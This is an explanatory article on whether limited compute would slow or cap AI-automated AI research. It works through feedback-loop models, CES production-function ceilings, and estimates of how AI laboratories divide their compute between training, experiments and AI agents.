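# Compute bottlenecks as a limit on AI-driven research

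## What does it mean for hardware to limit AI-driven research?

AI-driven research is research on artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems do a large part of the work. Developers already use AI systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that line counts measure quantity over quality and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

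If AI systems come to do all of this work, the supply of cognitive labour, the thinking work in research, will no longer depend on how many people a laboratory can hire, and AI progress could become much faster. But research also needs compute, because researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it. Compute is the computing work that AI hardware can do, counted in operations or in chips of a standard type. These chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, which manufacturers build for the arithmetic of AI models. Their number grows only as fast as factories, power and money allow, so cognitive labour might become plentiful while the hardware to test its results stays scarce.

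### The feedback loop

The prospect of much faster progress depends on a feedback loop. An AI system helps researchers find a better algorithm. "Algorithm" here covers everything except the hardware: the design of the model, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools around the finished system. The developer then uses the better algorithm to train a more capable model on the same chips. That model is more useful in research than its predecessor, so it helps find the next improvement.

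Economists measure the state of algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Training compute is the computation used in a model's final training run. If training a model takes 10,000 chips running for 100 days, and a year later a developer can train an equally capable one in the same time with 5,000 of the same chips, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They compare models by their error in predicting text, which is a narrower measure than general capability.

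Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute, and should get about the same model as one that keeps its old algorithms and uses six times as many chips. This holds only if an algorithmic gain multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every size of training run. Cunningham and colleagues use this as a working assumption, but concede in an appendix that past gains were greater for large runs.

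### Good's argument and its gap

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that such a loop could run away. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design still better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

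Even if every machine can design a better one, it is still open how much better the next one will be and how long the work will take, so "unquestionably" is too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), assumes that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives an example of what can happen without that assumption. If a machine's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, smarter machines always improve themselves faster, but over a time T intelligence grows only like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

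*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives several reasons why returns might diminish in this way, and two of them matter most for hardware. The first is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers sustained Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by adding large amounts of labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. The second is that the steps that are hardest to speed up limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and the last tenth consists of waiting for chips, the project finishes at most ten times faster.

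Chalmers also describes an argument from the 1980s and 1990s in which hardware speeds up progress instead of limiting it. In this "speed explosion", machines design faster chips and then run on them. If computing speed doubles after two years of the designers' work, designers running at twice the speed need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. This works only if manufacturers can produce each generation of chips as quickly as the machines design it. Recent versions of the argument avoid that difficulty by relying on better software instead of faster chips.

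Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy model of AI improving its own software on a fixed set of chips. At first the chips run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two months, the ideas in two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which take two researchers three months, and the third needs eighteen, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the model's efficiency becomes infinite at month eight, though physical limits would intervene before then. The loop speeds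 up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as people and hardware stay constant. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without additional hardware. Automation alone guarantees neither, since progress could still fizzle out after a laboratory hands all of its research to AI systems.

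Cunningham and colleagues turn the first definition into a condition, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the others fixed. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

*direct effect + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1*

where each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect is the change in the pace of discovery when algorithms are already 1 per cent better, apart from any help by AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The product in brackets is the feedback loop. Take invented values of 0.4 for the direct effect, 0.5 for capability on discovery and 1.4 for efficiency on capability. The sum is 1.1, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments now makes smarter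 AI less useful, so that 0.5 falls to 0.3, the sum drops to 0.82 and the acceleration ends. No algorithm has become worse and no AI less intelligent.

### Where compute enters the loop

A laboratory has four main uses for its compute, and a shortage has a different effect in each.

- **Training** turns better algorithms into a better model. Without enough training compute, an improvement stays on paper or the run takes longer.
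- **Experiments** are trial runs that test ideas and do not produce the released model. When experimental compute is short, ideas queue up untested, however many AI researchers are producing them.
- **Running AI researchers** takes inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. It sets how many copies can work at once and how long each can think about a problem.
- **Serving customers** takes inference compute too. It does nothing directly for research, but it brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

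The balance among these uses could shift quickly once AI can do a researcher's job. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, and Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train such a model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The first AI researchers might need a lot of compute for each task, which would reduce that number. Even so, a laboratory could expand its research staff enormously, but running the new AI researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments.

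A milder form of the problem already exists. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering work 1.6 times but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The gap arises because engineering is only part of the labour, better algorithms require experimental compute as well as labour, and better algorithms account for only part of progress, perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. These figures are one observer's guesses, but the reasoning also holds for other values.

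Besides hardware, Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible scarce input, along with human judgement in the parts of research that AI cannot yet do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the loop because models have improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and choosing what to investigate is not such a task. If he is right, the loop could stall even in a laboratory with more than enough chips.

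### Stop, cap or delay

People who say that compute will limit an intelligence explosion can mean at least three things. Hardware could stop the acceleration, so that each gain takes longer than the last. It could cap the speed, so that progress accelerates for a while and then settles at a fast but steady pace. Or it could delay the acceleration until more chips arrive or a long training run ends.

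The toy model with the papers illustrates all of them. The table starts from the accelerating case and changes only the effect of hardware. In the capped case, each doubling takes at least a month because its experiments need that long on the available chips. In the delayed case, doublings stay at two months each for a year, until new data centres open.

| Effect of hardware | Months per doubling | Doublings by month 6 | Doublings by month 12 | Afterwards |
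|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | 4 | no finite number | the model breaks down at month 8 |
| Stops the acceleration | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | 2 | 3 | ever slower |
| Caps the speed | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 1, 1 … | 4 | 10 | one doubling a month |
| Delays the acceleration | 2 (six times), then 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | 3 | 6 | the model breaks down at month 18 |

After six months, the capped and unlimited cases have both reached four doublings, so an observer who saw progress speeding up could not yet tell whether a ceiling lay ahead. The delayed case is well behind the capped one at month twelve but overtakes it before month eighteen, so a slow year is poor evidence that hardware has stopped progress.

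Progress can remain fast after it stops accelerating. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement whether or not they are speeding up, so someone who wants to know whether the world will have time to adapt may care little that a cap has ended the acceleration. Progress can also be fast if it starts slowing immediately after full automation. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, software doubles in the first month and every later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. This is by definition a fizzle, but it still yields about a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats the initial speed-up from automation, the acceleration after it and the peak rate of growth as separate questions. A ceiling on the peak rate would matter a great deal if it were low,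 but might hardly matter if it were very high.

The largest training runs occupy big data centres for months, and if every generation of AI needs such a run, new generations cannot arrive faster than that. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a thirtyfold gain, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a factor of ten left for a better model. Repeating this would make the runs shorter and shorter. The argument depends on developers being able to keep making such gains from shorter runs, which Eth and Davidson leave open.

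### A fixed stock of chips and a growing one

By definition, a software intelligence explosion happens on a constant stock of hardware. This assumption isolates whether better software alone can keep the feedback loop going, and nobody offers it as a forecast. Eth and Davidson say that hardware will probably not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues also begin with fixed compute, but later allow rising revenue to fund more of it. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

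With a fixed stock of chips, a shortage of experimental compute caps the speed of research, but the cap rises if the stock grows. If a laboratory's chips triple in a year, so can the number of experiments of a given size, and research may keep speeding up at a pace set by chip production and power supply. Hardware can thus rule out self-sustaining acceleration even while progress keeps accelerating because the supply of chips is growing. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that if software alone is too weak to drive an explosion, AI that designs better chips, or eventually builds them, might still drive one. It would come later, because new chip factories take longer to build than new models take to train.

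Algorithms improved quickly during years in which researchers also had more chips every year, so hardware growth may explain part of that progress. Eth and Davidson accept that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, which a fixed stock would not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a much stronger dependence, in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In its model, slower growth in compute therefore means slower progress, and a software-only explosion cannot occur. This impossibility follows from the model's assumptions rather than from data. Eth and Davidson think that better-chosen experiments and experiments that use less compute could make up for much of the missing hardware. How much they could make up depends on how laboratories now use their chips.

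## What do AI laboratories use their compute for?

AI laboratories seldom disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders rely on press reports, company filings and estimates of what each model cost to train. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about $500 million of the R&D compute spending, or roughly 10 per cent, went on the final training runs of released models.

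The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure spreads a larger cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Counting only $1 billion would raise the share spent on final runs to 12.5 per cent.

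Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. The run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $400 million, most of the estimated total for final runs. These ranges are wide, but even if the final runs cost twice the estimate, four-fifths of the R&D compute would have gone to other work.

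The remaining 90 per cent is an upper limit on experimental compute, because it also includes basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. Generating synthetic data for a released model is closer to training that model than to testing an idea.

### Other companies and later years

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies released.

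| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only computing services bought from others, so its true total is higher and the share of final runs may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

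Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

All these shares are of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the operations performed, because chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs, after failed jobs or during debugging, while chips in a final run are busy most of the time.

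OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew to a projected total of about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the growth went to work other than the final training run of GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Inference grew even faster. R&D took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but by Epoch's later count of AI chip users, the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Some of the chips that serve a developer's customers belong to cloud partners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that the developer may be unable to move them to research.

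The figures for Anthropic are less detailed and do not separate final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. These are company projections from near the end of the year.

### AI agents as a new user of research compute

The estimates for 2024 describe laboratories where people did nearly all the research. Since then, AI agents have begun to take up chips that experiments also need. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. It occupies chips while it reads and writes.

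OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a model release in July, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it doesn't give the starting share. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, taking almost nothing from experiments, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, taking half the laboratory's research compute. The growth figure alone shows only that the starting share was at most 1 per cent. Growth at this rate cannot continue for long, because the share cannot increase another 100-fold once it exceeds 1 per cent.

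OpenAI also reports that the number of tokens used by agents within the company grew about 22-fold over the same six months. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. If both figures covered the same work, and total research compute did not shrink, each token would have needed at least four and a half times as much compute as before. Larger models and longer inputs could explain part of that increase. The token figure may also cover a wider group of users, since OpenAI mentions teams in sales and finance.

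OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough estimate of agents' current share of R&D compute spending. It reports that the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at the list prices that outside developers pay, and that the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940. If the true average is $2,000 and the organisation has 2,000 members, the inference comes to about $1.5 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, agents account for about 6 per cent of R&D compute spending at list prices, and less at OpenAI's own cost.

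The headcount, the average and the division of the budget are assumptions, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three. It does agree with Cunningham and colleagues, who found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference for research, but thought it was probably still low compared with wages and experiments.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. The number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D, and 12 per cent of the compute for R&D that AI systems carried out. The Indian Express'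 *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that these shares are conservative, because when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

### How many AI researchers can the chips run?

Estimating how many chips a given number of AI agents needs requires assumptions about speed and workload. If an accelerator generates an average of 100 tokens a second, including the time it spends reading inputs, it produces 8.64 million tokens a day. If an AI researcher uses 2 million tokens in an eight-hour working day, or about 70 a second, one accelerator delivers 4.3 working days of AI labour every day, and 10,000 accelerators do the daily work of about 43,000 AI researchers. Each researcher works for eight of the 24 hours that the chips run, so about a third of them, or 14,000, are active at any moment.

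Both assumptions could be very wrong. Accelerators generate tokens faster when the model is small or when they process many requests at once. An AI researcher uses more tokens if it thinks longer or rereads large amounts of code. The table shows how many AI researchers 10,000 accelerators can run under different assumptions.

| Tokens per second per accelerator | 2 million tokens per working day | 10 million tokens per working day |
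|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43,000 | 8,600 |
| 300 | 130,000 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 432,000 | 86,000 |

OpenAI's own usage suggests the heavier workload. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Dividing the minimum average of $940 per human workday by 3.1 gives about $300 per agent-workday. That would buy 10 million output tokens at OpenAI's list price of $30 per million, but part of the money pays for processing inputs.

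An experiment at Anthropic gives an even lower count. Nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is $180 per eight-hour day, enough to rent 90 chip-hours at $2 each, so 10,000 accelerators could support only about 2,700 such researchers. The chips could probably support more agents if they ran nothing else, because the $18,000 may include the experiments that the agents ran, and a list price includes the seller's profit.

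Depending on the assumptions, the same chips could therefore run anywhere from a few thousand AI researchers to several hundred thousand. Under the first set of assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 agents running at once would need about 21,000 accelerators if they generated text without pause. If each accelerator produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would need about 2,100. Agents waiting for a program or an experiment to finish need almost none.

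Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands. At 4.3 researchers per chip, a workforce of 300,000 would need about 70,000 accelerators, roughly the number in the GPT-4.5 example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could run that workforce on a small part of its hardware. If each researcher used 10 million tokens per working day, the same workforce would need about 350,000 accelerators, and the effect on other research would be severe.

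### Moving chips from experiments to agents

A hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 accelerators for research. It uses 10,000 for a final training run, 80,000 for experiments and 10,000 for agents. Each experiment occupies 100 accelerators, and each accelerator used for agents runs 4.3 AI researchers. If the laboratory moves 10,000 accelerators from experiments to agents, the number of AI researchers doubles from 43,000 to 86,000, while the number of experiments that can run at once falls from 800 to 700.

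To gain overall, the laboratory must learn at least 14 per cent more from each remaining experiment. Twice as many researchers might manage that by choosing better ideas, checking code before a run starts and analysing results more thoroughly. But the benefit shrinks each time the laboratory cuts experiments to hire more researchers.

| Chips for agents | AI researchers | Experiments at once | Extra value needed from each experiment |
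|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 → 20,000 | +100% | 800 → 700 | 14% |
| 20,000 → 30,000 | +50% | 700 → 600 | 17% |
| 70,000 → 80,000 | +14% | 200 → 100 | 100% |

In the last row, the laboratory gives up half its experiments to make its workforce a seventh larger. But if a laboratory has only 1,000 chips running agents, adding 10,000 more makes the workforce eleven times as large, for the same loss of 100 experiments. This is one reason the agents' share could grow so quickly from a low base without much harm to other research.

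Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. Suppose that 10,000 chips for agents and 80,000 for experiments was already the best division, leaving aside wages and the final training run. The elasticities are then one-ninth for agents and eight-ninths for experiments. If they stay constant, moving 10,000 chips from experiments to agents lowers research effort by about 4 per cent, because doubling the agents raises it by 8 per cent and losing an eighth of the experiments lowers it by 11 per cent.

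A move of this size is worthwhile only if the old division of compute was wrong, for example because a new model has made agents more useful. The missing share matters because, by the same result, it would show how much a laboratory thinks more AI labour is worth. Laboratories can misjudge that value, and a share changing as fast as OpenAI's may lag behind the best division.

Agents could also replace some of the lost experiments by making better use of the chips. Suppose 80,000 chips for experiments do useful work 40 per cent of the time. If agents watched the runs and repaired failures, 70,000 chips could do the same amount of work by being useful 46 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented, but Denain and Wu describe failed jobs and idle periods, which suggests that agents could recover some lost time. After that, further gains must come from better ideas or smaller experiments.

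AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use most of its research compute for purposes other than running AI researchers. The AI researchers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the company's compute, experiments 35 per cent and synthetic data 20 per cent. The forecast is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a modest share of the chips is enough to run more AI researchers than experiments on the remaining chips can easily keep busy.

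### Waiting for compute

Besides chips, researchers wait for working code, help with faulty systems and decisions by colleagues. At OpenAI, agents have shortened some of these waits. Attendance at several teams' office hours for technical problems fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. As these waits shrink, running experiments on the chips takes up a larger share of each project's time.

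OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" for progress and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. It does not say how long experiments wait for chips. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have helped researchers prepare more experiments, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal in that time, and the count does not show whether experiments became smaller.

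An interruption in August gives better evidence that researchers had more work than their chips could handle. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips in use for Astra-class reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell by 59 per cent. Chips in use for the same kind of work on other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI also mentions anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the compute.

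If chips had been plentiful, most of those other projects could have run already, and the freed chips would have stood idle. Their quick reuse suggests that researchers had experiments waiting. It is less clear how valuable those experiments were, because researchers may use idle chips for experiments that would not have justified displacing others.

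## How much faster can research go if compute stays fixed?

Constant elasticities describe small changes well enough, such as moving a tenth of a laboratory's chips from experiments to agents, but full automation would be a large change. A laboratory could have a thousand times as much cognitive labour as today on the same chips, leaving each researcher with far fewer experiments to learn from. How much faster research could go depends on how well extra thinking makes up for having less compute per researcher.

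Economists analyse such cases with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

For AI research, K is compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the speed of research. Each equals 1 today, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight α is the elasticity of speed with respect to compute at that starting point. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). For example, if σ is 0.7 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of machines, a cost-minimising firm will use about 7 per cent more machines per worker. When σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), the inputs are complements and the scarce one sets a ceiling on research speed.

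To find the ceiling, keep compute at K = 1 and let labour grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the compute term remains in the brackets, and speed approaches

*Y = α^(1/ρ)*

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the exponent 1/ρ is −5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. No number of AI researchers could make research more than 32 times as fast as today, and even getting close would take an enormous workforce. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 0.63, the expression in brackets is 0.82, and research goes 2.8 times as fast. The table gives the speed for other values, all with α = 0.5.

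| ρ | σ | 10 × labour | 100 × labour | 1,000 × labour | 100,000 × labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α). Under this function, adding labour can increase research speed without limit, even with compute fixed. But with α = 0.5, speed grows with the square root of labour, so a thousand times the labour gives only about 32 times the speed.

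### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes the argument and responds to it. Epoch AI reasons that if thinking and experiments are complements, software can drive an acceleration only until compute runs short, and how soon that happens depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one for US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI thinks a value this low would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

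Davidson converts 0.7 to ρ = −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 5.7. Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.0. Other economic estimates of ρ, which he knows only second-hand, run from −1.2 to −0.15 and imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

All these ceilings assume that α is 0.5. α can change the result as much as ρ can, though Davidson treats it as less important. If a laboratory divides its budget well, α equals compute's share of research spending. If it spends twice as much on compute for experiments as on researchers, α is two-thirds, and the ceiling is 7.6 instead of 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 2.8 instead of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. If researchers account for two-thirds of the spending, the two ceilings are 243 and 15.6.

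Even a low limit on the speed-up would allow fast progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months. At 5.7 times that pace, it would double about eleven times in a year and improve about 2,500-fold, if later doublings were no harder than earlier ones.

### From factories to AI laboratories

Davidson thinks σ in AI research is probably closer to 1 than these estimates suggest, partly because most of them cover short periods and estimates over longer periods are higher. The Cobb–Douglas function, in which σ equals 1, describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that firms with more workers than their machines can occupy eventually invent methods that make better use of the workers. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in this way within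 days or weeks.

A weakness of this comparison is that economies kept adding machines as well as workers over those long periods, so their history does not show what happens when capital stays fixed. New research methods also need testing, which uses some of the scarce compute.

Davidson notes that, in the extreme case, an unlimited number of AI researchers could replace an experiment by working through the neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he grants that this is not feasible in practice. It also would not save compute when the stock of chips is fixed, because the AI researchers run on those same chips and their thinking would take far more compute than the experiment.

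Davidson also objects that the formula is being applied far outside the range of its data. In the studies behind the estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. With twice the labour, research goes 1.38 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0. These speeds differ by only about 2 per cent, even though research speed has a ceiling of 5.7 in the first case and no ceiling in the second. Economists have more sensitive methods than comparing output, such as measuring how firms respond to wages, but these also cover only the range that the firms experienced. The exact ceilings therefore deserve little trust, and the true ceiling could be lower or higher than the formula gives.

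Another difference is that studies of factories count workers, while AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight human AI researchers to guess how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, which would be a large gain from quality alone, but the sample is small and the answers are intuitions.

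The CES formula can also count a brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, in which case the same ceiling applies. Smarter researchers can exceed this ceiling only if they make each experiment more informative, which has the same effect as adding compute. For example, a hundred well-chosen runs might provide as much information as a thousand mediocre ones. This gain has a limit, because even a perfectly chosen experiment takes some compute, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

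### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's strongest reply is that K should measure the experiments researchers can run, which increase as algorithms improve even if the number of chips stays fixed. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given capability on the same chips. If running models becomes more efficient at the same rate, it can also run twice as many AI researchers. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling then rises with every improvement in algorithms.

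A sceptic can answer that experiments at a fixed level of capability lose their value as models improve. On this view, K should be the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 runs, each using 1 per cent of the compute of its largest run. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the laboratory could do 200 runs at the old level of capability with the same compute. But its largest run would also produce a better model, and a test at 1 per cent of that run's size would take as much compute as before. The laboratory could still do only 100 of these tests, so K would not change.

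Near-frontier experiments are also a more plausible K than raw compute because, in the formula, a shortage of either input limits research. If K is raw compute, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, adding compute without researchers could never speed research up more than 32-fold. Laboratories' compute has grown far faster than their research staff for over a decade, so if K were raw compute, staff should by now be the bottleneck and laboratories should have little use for more chips. Yet they keep buying them. The number of near-frontier experiments has not outpaced staff in this way, because the largest training runs have grown too.

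Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of the compute of frontier runs, and that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI, which predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence that developers can predict how a known method will behave at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that small runs can identify which new method will be better at that scale.

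The choice of K affects measurements as well as theory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get opposite answers on whether labour can replace compute, depending on which of the two definitions of K they use.

### One route around the bottleneck

With a negative ρ, the CES formula describes a process that is only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Davidson thinks that AI research may instead have several alternative routes to progress, so that limited compute would block the explosion only if it blocked all of them. Researchers could extrapolate from small runs, design much better experiments, or have models produce training data for their successors. They could also improve scaffolding, the software around a finished model that lets it use tools or split up a task. Eth and Davidson even consider that the field might abandon training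 and design AI systems explicitly, which would take far fewer experiments.

Even where research can continue without more compute, the gains have to be large enough. Eth and Davidson report that single improvements to finished models, such as better prompts or scaffolding, often have the same effect in a particular domain as training with five times the compute, and occasionally a hundred times. A fivefold gain is a little over two doublings, so an intelligence explosion would need a long series of such improvements in many domains. Producing training data also takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems might become very good at particular kinds of optimisation without learning to make other algorithmic improvements. The feedback loop would then stall on the improvements they could not make.

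Davidson also thinks the ceilings are too low, because he considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the software and stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear. He notes that a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such measures. But this is a direct judgement about the maximum speed, which is the quantity in dispute, so it will not persuade someone who starts with a different judgement. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply defend a low maximum.

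### Davidson's estimate of the chances

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. He finds little difference between values in this range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With α = 0.5, the difference appears earlier. Research with ρ = 0 is three times as fast as with ρ = −0.2 when labour has grown 1,000-fold, and sixteen times as fast when it has grown 100,000-fold.

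He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks, which averages eight times the recent pace.

The manufacturing estimate rules this out. At 5.7 times the recent pace, only eleven doublings would fit in a year, even if none were harder than the last. But Davidson's definition excludes even a thousandfold improvement in a year, which most people would find drastic, so progress could be very fast even if his event is unlikely.

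### Why a high speed can fade

Even research at 32 times today's speed will not keep producing improvements 32 times as fast, because the improvements get harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe this with an equation that Jones proposed in 1995:

*growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ*

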